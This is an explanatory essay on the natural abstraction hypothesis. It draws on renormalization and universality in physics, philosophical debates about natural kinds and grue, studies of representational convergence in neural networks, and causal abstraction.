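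Physicists needed renormalization for systems that have no gap between fast and slow variables. For example, at 374 °C and high pressure, water reaches a critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Kadanoff (2011), in *Relating Theories via Renormalization*, describes how a clear fluid turns milky near such a point because its density varies over larger and larger regions, which scatter light. At the critical point itself, there are denser and thinner patches of every size, so no region is large enough for the fluctuations within it to average out.

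The Ising model of a magnet has the same difficulty in a simpler form. Each site on a grid holds a spin, equal to +1 or −1, and neighbours tend to agree. The probability of a configuration is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(K\sum_{\langle i,j\rangle} s_i s_j\Big)$$

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. The coupling $K$ is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. In a hot magnet, $K$ is small and the spins are almost independent. In a cold one, at least in two or three dimensions, most of them line up. The critical point lies in between.

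### Block spins

Kadanoff's procedure has four steps:

1. Group the spins into blocks, for example three by three.
2. Average each block by replacing its nine spins with one that points the way most of them do.
3. Rescale all lengths by a factor of three, so that the new spins are as close together as the old ones were.
4. Compare parameters by finding the coupling $K'$ at which an ordinary Ising model would behave like the new spins.

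The magnet looks hotter from further away if $K'$ is smaller than $K$, and colder if it is larger. At the critical point the two are equal and the magnet looks the same at every scale. *In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff* (Wegner, 2016) credits this argument with explaining the scaling laws that Benjamin Widom had found shortly before. But a three-by-three block has 512 states, and Kadanoff gave no reason why two should be enough to represent them. Wilson called the picture "absurd" (quoted in *Rethinking Renormalization for Quantum Phase Transitions*), although he built his own theory on it.

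For a one-dimensional chain, you can do the whole calculation exactly if you replace the averaging with a simpler rule, which is to keep every second spin and sum over the possible values of the others. For three neighbouring spins, summing over the middle one gives

$$\sum_{s_2=\pm 1} e^{K s_1 s_2 + K s_2 s_3} = 2\cosh\big(K(s_1+s_3)\big)$$

This is $2\cosh 2K$ if the outer spins agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling $K'$ between the outer spins would give weights in the ratio $e^{K'}$ to $e^{-K'}$. The two descriptions therefore match if $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$, which rearranges to

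$$\tanh K' = \tanh^2 K$$

Starting from $K = 1$, the coupling soon disappears:

| Original spacing of the remaining spins | Coupling | Neighbours that agree | Bits that neighbours share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 67% | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.009 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 51% | 0.0001 |

At large enough scales, the chain looks like a row of independent coin tosses. The friends who pass on the result of a toss, each with a one-in-ten chance of error, form an Ising chain with $K$ of about 1.1. If you leave out every second friend, neighbours in the remaining chain disagree 18% of the time. Renormalizing this chain therefore means applying the data-processing inequality over longer and longer distances.

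A fixed point is a set of parameters that the procedure leaves unchanged. The chain has only two, $K = 0$ and infinite $K$, and every finite coupling flows to zero. This is why a one-dimensional magnet has no critical point above absolute zero.

### Relevant and irrelevant parameters

In two dimensions each spin has four neighbours. Summing over a spin couples all four neighbours to one another, both in pairs and as a group, so the result is no longer a simple Ising model, and each repetition adds further couplings. Earlier physicists kept a few of these and dropped the rest. According to Kadanoff, Wilson's insight was to include from the start every coupling that the symmetries allow. Each step then turns one list of couplings into another, and you can ask where the list ends up after many steps.

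Away from a phase transition, the blocks eventually grow larger than the correlated patches, and the couplings between blocks fade, as they do in the chain. At an abrupt transition, such as ordinary boiling, the list flows to a fixed point with strong couplings. At a critical point, it settles at a fixed point where the couplings are neither zero nor infinite.

Close to a fixed point, you can combine the couplings so that each combination's distance $h$ from its fixed value is simply multiplied by a constant when lengths grow by a factor $\ell$:

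$$h' = \ell^{\,y}\, h$$

A parameter is relevant if $y$ is positive, so it grows with scale, and irrelevant if $y$ is negative, so it shrinks. In the rare case where $y$ is zero, it is marginal.

The three-dimensional Ising model has two relevant parameters, the difference from the critical temperature and the magnetic field. The exponents calculated in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes et al., 2024) imply that each doubling of scale multiplies the temperature difference by 3.0 and the field by 5.6. The most persistent irrelevant parameter shrinks to about 56% of its size with each doubling, so ten doublings reduce it roughly 300-fold. A magnet whose temperature is 0.1% from critical looks critical up to scales of very roughly 80 atoms, beyond which the difference becomes obvious.

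These rates show how much of an irrelevant detail remains in a finite system, although the sharp distinction between phases exists only in an infinite one.

### Why fluids behave like magnets

Since irrelevant parameters fade, many different models flow to the same fixed point and behave alike at large scales. Physicists call this universality. The central limit theorem is an example. If you add independent random numbers with mean zero in pairs and divide each sum by $\sqrt{2}$, the spread stays the same. The normal distribution is a fixed point of this step. Each repetition of the step halves the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution's. Cauchy-distributed numbers never approach the normal distribution, because their spread is infinite.

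Fluids and uniaxial magnets, whose spins point one way or the other along a single axis, belong to the same class as the three-dimensional Ising model. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature $T_c$ from below, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks in proportion to $(T_c - T)^\beta$. A magnet's magnetisation shrinks in the same way, and so does the difference in composition between two liquids that are about to mix. The exponents of Chang and colleagues imply that $\beta$ is 0.326 for all of them, whereas the older theory of van der Waals gives 0.5. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* and *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* collect measurements, including these:

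| System | Measured $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| Liquid and vapour | 0.324 ± 0.002 |
| Liquid and vapour, another experiment | 0.341 ± 0.002 |
| Two liquids | 0.327 ± 0.002 |
| Carbon tetrachloride and perfluoroheptane | 0.324 ± 0.005 |
| Carbon tetrachloride and another fluorocarbon | 0.289 ± 0.006 |
| The magnet U₃P₄ | 0.315 ± 0.015 |

Most of the values agree with the theory, but 0.341 and 0.289 differ from it by several times their stated errors. Still, all six are much closer to 0.326 than to 0.5, even though the substances have almost nothing else in common. For another class, which includes liquid helium as it turns superfluid, *Conformal bootstrap* (2025) reports that theory and a very precise experiment disagree in the fourth digit.

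The mathematics is less complete than this agreement suggests. *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap* (2026) proves the first rigorous bounds on the numbers that determine the Ising exponents, but only for an idealised theory with extra symmetry. Physicists universally believe that a lattice of spins behaves like this theory at large scales, but applying the bounds to the lattice requires assuming it.

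### Keeping information about the surroundings

Kadanoff guessed that a majority vote would be a good summary of a block, but for many systems nobody knows what to guess. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed a general rule. You take a small region $V$, skip a buffer around it, and call everything beyond the buffer the environment $E$. Then you choose a fixed number of coarse variables $H$, calculated from $V$, that maximise

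$$I(H;E)$$

The buffer is there because neighbouring spins share a great deal of information that never gets much further.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained neural networks to do this using simulated configurations and no other information about the physics. Given a two-by-two block of Ising spins and one coarse variable, the network weighted the four spins equally, which reproduces Kadanoff's block spin. Repeating the step on 128-by-128 grids located the critical temperature to within 1%. It also gave 1.0 ± 0.15 for the exponent that controls the size of correlated patches; the exact value in two dimensions is 1.

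Koch-Janusz and Ringel's harder test used dominoes that cover a grid without gaps or overlaps. The right large-scale variables are patterns of dominoes that behave like an electric field. Physicists had found these patterns only through an ingenious mathematical mapping, but the network found them from samples alone. The test also included some pairs of spins as a distraction. They formed a conspicuous pattern but had no effect on anything far away, and the network ignored them.

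Similar networks trained in the usual way, to reproduce the data, learned different features from the same dominoes. This matters for the universality claim because many learners train this way, and they may have no reason to keep the features a physicist keeps, even if they observe the same world.

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, showed why the rule works. They used the information bottleneck to compress a region of a cylindrical lattice while preserving information about the environment beyond a long buffer. For systems that a field theory describes, they proved that the best compressed summary depends on the region only through its most relevant quantity in Wilson's sense. In the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical point, that quantity is the magnetisation. Across a buffer as long as the cylinder's circumference,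 a signal in the magnetisation falls to 46% of its strength and a signal in the energy to 0.2%. With a longer buffer, the summary needs to keep only the magnetisation.

Wentworth's rule in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, to keep whatever information is relevant far away, is almost the same as Koch-Janusz and Ringel's. They keep as much of this information as a fixed number of variables can hold, so the two rules coincide whenever that number is large enough. Wentworth's version applies to any network of variables, but the user must choose what counts as nearby. Physicists have to make a similar choice, because most forms of renormalization need an ordering of the variables in advance (*Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, 2021).

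The exact form of Wentworth's condition also appears in physics. Chen (2026), in *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models*, calls a renormalization scheme ideal, following earlier work, if each step preserves all the mutual information between a region and the rest of the system:

$$I(X'; \text{rest}) = I(X; \text{rest})$$

Here $X'$ is the coarse version of the region $X$, and the condition defines $X'$ as a sufficient statistic of $X$ for the rest of the system. Chen's standard example is the one-dimensional Ising chain. In a stretch of three spins, only the two end spins interact directly with the rest of the chain, so dropping the middle one loses no information about the rest. You can also undo the step statistically by redrawing each dropped spin given its two neighbours, much as in Wentworth's resampling. Any such scheme discards information,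 but an ideal one discards only what has no bearing on the surroundings. *Informational and algebraic renormalization group* (2026) proves for quantum systems that the total information discarded never falls under successive compatible coarse-grainings.

One of Chen's own models complicates the idea that large-scale information must be redundant. Its spins sit on a tree, and each parent spin determines its children through a noisy code. At a particular noise level, two distant spins share no information until you know other spins, just as two random input bits of an exclusive-or are independent until you know the output. This conditional information declines only slowly as the system grows. The model is artificial, but it shows that noise doesn't always destroy such joint information quickly.

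### Did Wentworth draw on renormalization?

In April 2020 Wentworth conjectured that large classes of models behave alike when many hidden variables lie between the things you observe, which he called universal behaviour. He simulated networks of normally distributed variables and found that, as he strengthened the connections, most of the variables switched quite suddenly from nearly independent to nearly perfectly correlated. He compared this to melting and the magnetisation of iron, which are both phase transitions, so he may also have had the physicists' sense of "universal" in mind.

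He didn't mention renormalization there or in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, however, and he seems never to have cited it as a source. A comment under *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, evidently by Wentworth, names a different influence on the resampling approach, a paper by John Baez and Brendan Fong that extends Noether's theorem, which links conserved quantities to symmetries, to random processes. He therefore probably developed his ideas independently of Koch-Janusz and Ringel, despite the close match.

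### From materials to minds

Universality in physics concerns different materials, whereas the universality claim concerns different minds, and neither implies the other. Physical universality doesn't even follow human concepts, since it puts water and certain magnets in one class and no everyday word covers both. It also leaves out much of what people want to know about water, such as its critical temperature, which depends on the details of the molecules.

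Physics does have a closer parallel to agreement between minds. Physicists can coarse-grain by taking the majority vote of each block of spins, by dropping alternate spins or by removing short wavelengths. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) notes that many such schemes lead to the same large-scale theory. However, their coarse variables differ. For example, the majority value of a block often differs from the value of a given spin inside it. Two minds could likewise make the same large-scale predictions with concepts that don't match one to one.

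*Invariance before structure* (2026) nevertheless attributes the convergence of separately trained neural networks to the mechanism behind physical universality. It calls this mechanism parameter-space compression, in which large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of a model's parameters. The paper contrasts it with state-space compression, in which a coarse description of the system's current state is enough for prediction. In the Ising model, temperature and field are parameters, and block spins are a compressed state. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs both kinds of compression, since it covers latent variables like temperature as well as summaries of particular objects.

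The best evidence that parameter-space compression extends beyond physics comes from Machta, Chachra and colleagues' *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013). They measured how much data it would take to infer each combination of a model's parameters. In one model, particles hop along a line with seven adjustable probabilities. After a single hop, all seven are equally easy to infer. After many hops, the rate at which particles appear, their average drift and their rate of spreading are much easier to infer than the other details of the hopping rule, which become very hard to recover.

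Machta and colleagues then observed fewer and fewer of the spins in a two-dimensional Ising model with 13 parameters at its critical point. Only the two relevant parameter combinations, temperature and field, remained about as easy to infer as before. Models of radioactive decay and of signalling inside cells showed a similar hierarchy, with some combinations needing about ten billion times as much data to infer as others. They acknowledged that many sciences lack a clear separation between small and large scales, so researchers in those fields can't coarse-grain their models systematically. The results are good evidence that a few parameter combinations often dominate a model's predictions, but they don't show that two people who start with different models will find the same few.

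Renormalization is also least precise for the objects that people name. Greenspan and colleagues note that relevant and irrelevant parameters are most sharply divided near a fixed point, and a tree is not near one. As you zoom out from cells to leaves, branches and forests, you need new variables at each stage, and the description never settles into a form that further zooming leaves unchanged. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method could handle part of this because it chooses new coarse variables at every step. But it would then be searching for good summaries without a fixed point to guarantee that different starting details lead to the same result.

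Distance gives physicists a natural scale, but many human concepts have nothing like it. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) describes the lack of any standard notion of scale, in data or in models, as a critical gap. Greenspan and colleagues hope to use renormalization to understand neural networks but don't claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense. They write that two things might count as near each other because they are neighbouring pixels, neighbouring words or similar patterns inside a network, and that a poor choice of measure could produce summaries nobody can interpret. It is even less clear how to define distance for concepts such as debt or promise.

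Even where distance is clear, renormalization doesn't show where one object ends and the next begins. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that people can pick chunks of the world whose distant effects have small summaries. A physicist can start the grid anywhere in a uniform magnet, because every block is as good as any other. But in a garden, it matters a lot whether a chunk contains a whole tree or half a tree and some of the fence.

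## Whether the world fixes the categories minds use

Almost everyone who looks at the garden sees a tree and a fence, and nobody has a word for an object made of half the tree and half the fence. According to the universality claim, this is mostly because of the garden itself, since any mind that had to predict it would find trees and fences more useful categories than mixtures of the two. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the world can settle which categories minds use, and the doubters mainly argued that observations alone can't settle it.

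### Grue, ravens and similarity

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second rule implies that emeralds first examined in 2050 or later will be blue.

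Goodman answered the objection that "grue" mentions a date and "green" doesn't by pointing out that this depends on which words you start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue if examined before 2050, otherwise bleen", so to them green would be the word that mentions a date. A more promising objection is that a grue detector needs a clock, while a sensor behind a green filter can detect green without one. This objection relies on how light behaves and not on the logic of evidence, so it already assumes that the world favours some categories.

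In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine connected grue with Carl Hempel's raven puzzle. A black raven supports the rule that all ravens are black. This rule is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf should support it too, which seems absurd. Quine answered that only kinds support generalisation, and that non-ravens and non-black things, unlike ravens and black things, don't form kinds.

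He then had to explain what a kind is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), he regarded kinds and similarity as nearly the same notion and found neither easy to define. Counting shared properties doesn't measure similarity if every set of things counts as a property, because an emerald then shares as many properties with a trombone as with another emerald. Ten objects, for example, form 1,024 sets, and any two of the objects belong together to exactly 256 of them.

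Quine thought people are born with a sense of similarity. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he credits natural selection for the fit between this sense and the regularities of nature. This is close to the argument for universality, except that evolution does the learning. But Quine thought science often overrules this inborn sense. For example, people feel strongly that things of the same colour are alike, although they may have little else in common. He expected each mature science to replace general similarity with something more specific. In zoology, this can be how recently two animals had a common ancestor. If he was right, the single mathematical definition Wentworth is looking for, which would cover temperature, trees and cars, may not exist.

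*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), evidently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, divides philosophical problems into those that AI must solve and those it must evade. It tentatively puts the question of whether the world fixes the categories minds use in the second group.

### Models that agree on every prediction

Observing an emerald dug up in 2050 will settle whether emeralds are green or grue, but in 1975 Quine considered rival theories that no observation could ever separate. An easy way to produce such a pair is to take a physics textbook and swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout. The new book contradicts the old one but makes the same predictions. Quine agreed with the ordinary view that the two books state the same theory in different words. He left open whether our theory of the world must also have rivals that no redefinition of terms could reconcile with it.

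Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proved that a theory has rivals that make the same predictions if it is consistent, it posits infinitely many unobservable entities, and a computer could list its axioms. The proof holds under every definition of "same predictions" and "same theory" that he considered.

Wentworth and Lorell start from the same kind of indeterminacy, but in probabilistic models. Suppose Alice thinks a coin has a fixed unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Bob imagines an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Each toss draws a ball at random, red for heads, and returns it with another of the same colour. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, both give the next head a probability of

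$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

so they agree about every possible sequence. Yet Alice's model contains a number that never changes, and Bob's contains a collection of balls that grows with every toss.

Alice and Bob can still translate between their models in this case. Once you know what is in Bob's urn after a long batch of tosses, the earlier tosses don't help you predict the next batch any better, so the contents mediate between the two batches. The proportion of red balls also comes very close to Alice's bias. The theorem on natural latents would lead you to expect this, because either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias closely. Quine's problem remains for any part of a model that isn't a natural latent.

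In computational mechanics, a signal's causal states form the smallest model that predicts it as well as possible, and this model is essentially unique. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reports a 2001 proof of this uniqueness but does not try to settle whether it answers Quine. The result would support universality only if minds actually seek the smallest model and observe the same signal.

### Property clusters and real patterns

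Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, defended natural kinds without requiring every member to share a defining property. On his account, a kind is a family of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. A member can lack some of these properties, so a duck that loses a leg is still a duck. The mechanism keeps exceptions from spreading. Few people are taller than 2.5 metres, for instance, because children inherit their height from their parents, and the disorders that cause extreme height tend to shorten life.

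Boyd's kinds can have vague edges, unlike chemical elements. An atom with 17 protons is chlorine and one with 18 is argon, with nothing in between. The universality claim requires categories to be only roughly discrete, so Boyd's kinds may be enough. But deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins seems to involve convention, as the philosopher Carl Craver objected, and that lets human interests influence the categories again. Matthew Slater proposed dropping the mechanism and requiring only that the cluster be stable. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* instead uses information to define how properties cluster, partly to accommodate species whose members come in several distinct forms.

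Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a test, applicable to any data, for whether a pattern is real. Dennett printed pictures of 900 dots in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, with different amounts of noise added. You can transmit any such picture dot by dot in 900 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

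If noise reverses 1% of the dots, you can send the striped pattern and then specify the exceptions in about 73 bits. At 25% noise, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so describing the stripes still shortens the message. At 50%, it no longer does. The exceptions have to be coded efficiently, because a plain list of positions takes nearly ten bits per exception and stops saving space at about 90 exceptions.

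The savings can be far larger, as in Dennett's example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. Anyone who recognised that it was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, without calculating the state of any cell. Dennett thought beliefs and desires are real in this sense, because they make people's behaviour much easier to predict.

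Compression doesn't solve the grue problem, however, because the length of a description depends on the language, and a language with a short word for grue makes the grue rule shorter. Description lengths in any two programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. That number is negligible for a vast data set, but grue can be defined in a short sentence, so the translation program can easily be longer than the difference in length between the two rules.

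### Common causes and categories

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach looked for the reason that separate events go together. If several actors in a company fall ill on the same night, you suspect that they ate the same food. Let $A$ and $B$ be the illnesses of two actors and $C$ the bad food. Reichenbach required that a common cause make each illness more likely, and that the illnesses be conditionally independent given whether it occurred. It follows that

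$$P(A,B) - P(A)P(B) = P(C)\,P(\bar C)\,\big[P(A\mid C)-P(A\mid\bar C)\big]\big[P(B\mid C)-P(B\mid\bar C)\big]$$

where $\bar C$ means that the food is good. Suppose the food is bad on 5% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 80% if it is bad and 2% if it is good. Both are then ill on 3.2% of nights, compared with 0.35% if their illnesses were unrelated. The difference, 2.9 percentage points, is the right-hand side of the formula.

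Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, applied the same structure to words in a series of posts in 2008. He imagined a factory that sorts "bleggs", which are mostly blue, egg-shaped and rich in vanadium, from "rubes", which are mostly red, cubic and rich in palladium. If you plot every object in a space with one dimension for each feature, the bleggs and rubes form two clusters. Colour helps you predict the metal inside, but once you know that an object is a blegg, its colour no longer helps. Once you know an object's category in this sense, its features are independent of one another.

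This is the mediation condition on natural latents, with features as the parts. Reichenbach's $C$ has to be a cause, while a blegg's category only has to account for the correlations. Neither Reichenbach nor Yudkowsky required redundancy, the condition that each part reveal the latent.

Suppose bleggs and rubes are equally common and each feature is atypical one time in ten. Colour alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the category, so redundancy holds only poorly. Five features together leave only 0.04 bits. If objects have ten such features, you can divide the features into two groups of five, and the category becomes a good approximate natural latent. A category with many typical features therefore nearly meets both conditions, while one with two or three may meet only the first.

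### From clusters to agreement between minds

These ideas give an argument for universality, the claim that different minds end up with the same categories. The argument is that properties in the world come in clusters, and any mind that has to predict the world gains by finding them.

Children learn words quickly, which is some evidence that human minds look for such clusters. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth compared babies, who need only one or two examples to learn a word, with a learner that uses brute force. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible million-bit images, and a learner with no preference among the ways of sorting them into apples and non-apples would need roughly that many labelled examples.

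Hardly anyone denies that properties cluster, but they may cluster in too many ways to fix a single set of categories. Whales resemble mammals in having lungs and producing milk, and fish in having fins and living at sea. A ministry that regulates boats and nets might sensibly group them with fish. In a 2014 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander used this kind of reasoning to defend ancient peoples who classified whales as fish. The philosopher John Dupré went further with what he called promiscuous realism, the view that nature contains countless overlapping kinds and that our interests determine which we use. He considered it legitimate, for instance, both for gardeners to call callas and cannas lilies and for botanists to exclude them from the lily genus.

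The best reply is that some clusters support many more predictions than others. If you learn that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal, you can predict its hair, its warm blood, the bones of its ear and much of its biochemistry. You can predict far less from learning that it lives in the sea. A mind can also use both categories, and the universality claim requires only that minds draw on a common stock. This second reply is sound, but the larger the stock, the less likely two minds are to have learned the same part of it. Charlie Steiner, whom *Natural Abstractions* cites, suggested that there might be too many nearly identical abstractions for the idea to help with alignment.

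How useful a category is to a mind also depends on what that mind wants. According to Hacking's *Natural Kinds* (2007), Goodman claimed only that some kinds are relevant to some purposes. Dennett borrows an example from William Wimsatt in which a bird hunts insects one at a time, while an anteater averages over a patch of ground full of ants. Only the bird needs the concept of an individual insect. This case poses little problem for the view that the world fixes categories, because anyone who knew where each ant was could work out the anteater's average.

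Dennett's case of two gamblers is harder to reconcile with the view that the world fixes the categories minds use. Jones bets on a simple pattern that fails a third of the time. Brown has found more structure in what Jones treats as noise and fails only 5% of the time, but takes longer to calculate each bet. At even odds, Jones gains a third of a stake per bet on average and Brown gains nine-tenths, so Jones earns more if he can place three bets for every one of Brown's. Both patterns are real, and the better choice depends on how easily the gambler can calculate. Machines with much more memory and speed than people might reasonably choose Brown's.

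Dennett thought two patterns could conflict permanently. Two people might interpret a third person's beliefs differently, each predicting her behaviour well overall but disagreeing about particular acts, and about which acts were noise. He argued that there might be no deeper fact that made one of them right. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't apply to this case because it assumes that the agents make the same predictions.

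Wentworth accepted in the AXRP interview that good performance alone doesn't determine a mind's internal structure. A system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and still behave optimally. He expected evolution and training to constrain that structure further, because they tend to favour solutions that still work after small changes to the system or its data. This is plausible for encryption, which such changes easily break, but he offered it as an expectation, not a theorem.

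The last step, from minds finding clusters to minds finding the same clusters, assumes that they observe similar things. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* states this restriction. Newly landed aliens might lack our concepts, but should acquire some of them after looking around with senses that detect some of the same signals. Language models have mostly observed text that people wrote, so human concepts inside them could come from those people rather than from the world. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people chose what the instruments detect and where to point them.

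Two kinds of evidence avoid part of this problem. *Natural Abstractions* cites reports of human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. People invented the rules, but the concepts must have come from the game. The review also cites work on animals. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, although only some mammals arrange these neurons in the pinwheel-shaped maps found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Evolution has therefore arrived at the same feature in very different brains, though an edge is much simpler than the category "tree".

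### Convergence in neural networks

Machine-learning researchers had begun to test for convergence before Wentworth stated his hypothesis. A 2015 study by Li and colleagues, which *Natural Abstractions* dates to 2014, found some features in only one network. It also found groups of neurons that covered the same small range of features in several networks, though the individual neurons divided that range differently, much as two people might agree on a map but draw its grid lines at different angles. This is stronger evidence that networks share information than that they share categories.

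By 2019 some alignment researchers expected AI systems to develop more human-like abstractions as they improved, up to a point. Evan Hubinger attributed a version of this view to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In this version, weak models have confused concepts and stronger ones have crisp concepts that people recognise, but models well beyond human ability, for which alignment matters most, may have alien ones.

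In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits (small groups of connected neurons that compute something) form across models and tasks. They had found a few simple features, such as curve detectors, in several families of vision networks, but called this evidence anecdotal. Edge and curve detectors are close to the most efficient way to encode small patches of an image, so it isn't surprising that different networks learn them. The same researchers also found neurons that respond to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, a combination that no human language has a word for.

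Networks can also learn different rules that, like green and grue, agree on almost all familiar cases but differ on new ones. In a 2019 study that *Natural Abstractions* cites, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in random choices during this training, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. But on sentences that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

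In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the boldest claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks with different data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their tests used about a thousand captioned pictures. For each one, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest overlap was only 16%, compared with about 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues asked whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or a sign of major differences. Wentworth and Lorell read the result generously when they cite the study as evidence that modern networks largely converge.

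Later work has both strengthened and narrowed the claim. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the internal codes of different text models without any matched examples. Their best translations scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 means that the translated and true codes point in exactly the same direction. This is impressive evidence of shared structure, but nearly all of these models had learned from human text, so the structure may come from what people write rather than from the world.

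In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that common measures of similarity between networks rise simply because the networks are wider or deeper. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the networks' overall geometry disappeared. The networks' representations still often matched in which items were close neighbours, even between vision and language models, but not in the distances between those items, so the networks share some of what Quine called a sense of similarity.

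## Causal abstraction: when a simpler causal model is faithful

Shared clusters are evidence about which things go together, but people also use concepts to change things. A barometer predicts rain well, but moving its needle doesn't stop the rain. A simpler causal model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one when interventions in the two models give matching results. People can then use the simpler model to choose actions as well as to make predictions.

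### Red or scarlet

Philosophers came to the topic by asking which level of description identifies the cause of an event. In 1992 Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, that has learned to peck only at red targets and pecks when shown a scarlet one. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo held that the target's being red caused her to peck and that its being scarlet did not. "Scarlet" is too specific, because she would also have pecked at crimson. In Yablo's terms, red is more proportional to the effect.

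Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, takes the milder view that both claims are true, but one is more useful for explaining what Sophie does. He counts something as a cause if intervening on it would change the effect, and swapping the scarlet target for a green one would have stopped Sophie pecking.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objected that criteria like proportionality either fail to favour high-level explanations or favour nearly empty ones. For example, "the target was red or something else made Sophie peck" matches her pecking even better than "the target was red". In response, Woodward reformulated proportionality to permit coarse descriptions without requiring them. A complete physical description would then do at least as well as "red", but Woodward replies that nobody ever has one. This reply is sensible for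 human explanations, but it makes the choice of level depend on what the explainer can know.

He also introduced a condition that has more in common with the natural abstraction hypothesis. As *Autonomy generalised* summarises it, low-level details matter when you consider them alone, but some become irrelevant once you fix the high-level facts. If $H$ is the high-level variable, $L$ the detail and $Y$ the effect, then

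$$P(Y \mid do(H=h),\, do(L=l)) = P(Y \mid do(H=h))$$

for every $l$ compatible with $h$. As long as the target is red, changing it from scarlet to crimson makes no difference. This is close to Wentworth's rule of keeping only what is relevant far away, with interventions in place of observations.

### Interventions and total cholesterol

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of other variables and of chance factors from outside the model. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Suppose that air pressure is low half the time, that the barometer needle copies it, and that it rains on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. If you see a low needle, the chance of rain is 80%. If you turn the needle to "low" by hand, its equation no longer involves the pressure, and the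 chance of rain stays at the overall average:

$$P(\text{rain} \mid N=\text{low}) = 0.8, \qquad P(\text{rain} \mid do(N=\text{low})) = 0.45$$

A summary can fail in a less obvious way if it combines things with different effects. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used the example of cholesterol in 2004, and *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) retells it. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease. They tested this by assigning patients to diets that changed it, but some experiments found that raising it increased heart disease and others found the opposite. The current consensus is that there are two relevant kinds of cholesterol: harmful LDL and protective HDL.

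To see the problem in numbers, suppose a patient's risk score is

$$R = \text{LDL} - 2\,\text{HDL}$$

plus a constant. One diet raises LDL by 20 units and another raises HDL by 20. Both raise total cholesterol by 20, but the first adds 20 to the risk score and the second subtracts 40. If a fraction $s$ of the increase is LDL, the score changes by $20(3s-2)$, which can be anything from −40 to +20. The instruction "raise total cholesterol by 20" therefore has no definite effect.

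Total cholesterol could still be a good predictor. Suppose LDL and HDL vary independently between people, with standard deviations of 30 and 10. Differences in total cholesterol are then mostly differences in LDL, and the total has a correlation of 0.61 with the risk score. That is a good reason for a statistician who only observes patients to keep the total, even though it gives a doctor no basis for choosing between the two diets.

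### Grouping images by what they cause

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) worked out how to build a causal variable from raw data, in their case the pixels of an image. They put two images in the same class if showing either one would have the same effect on some behaviour, such as whether a person presses a button. The visual cause of the behaviour is the variable that records an image's class. They based this on computational mechanics, in which causal states group histories that give the same predictions about the future, and added the distinction between observing an image and intervening to produce it.

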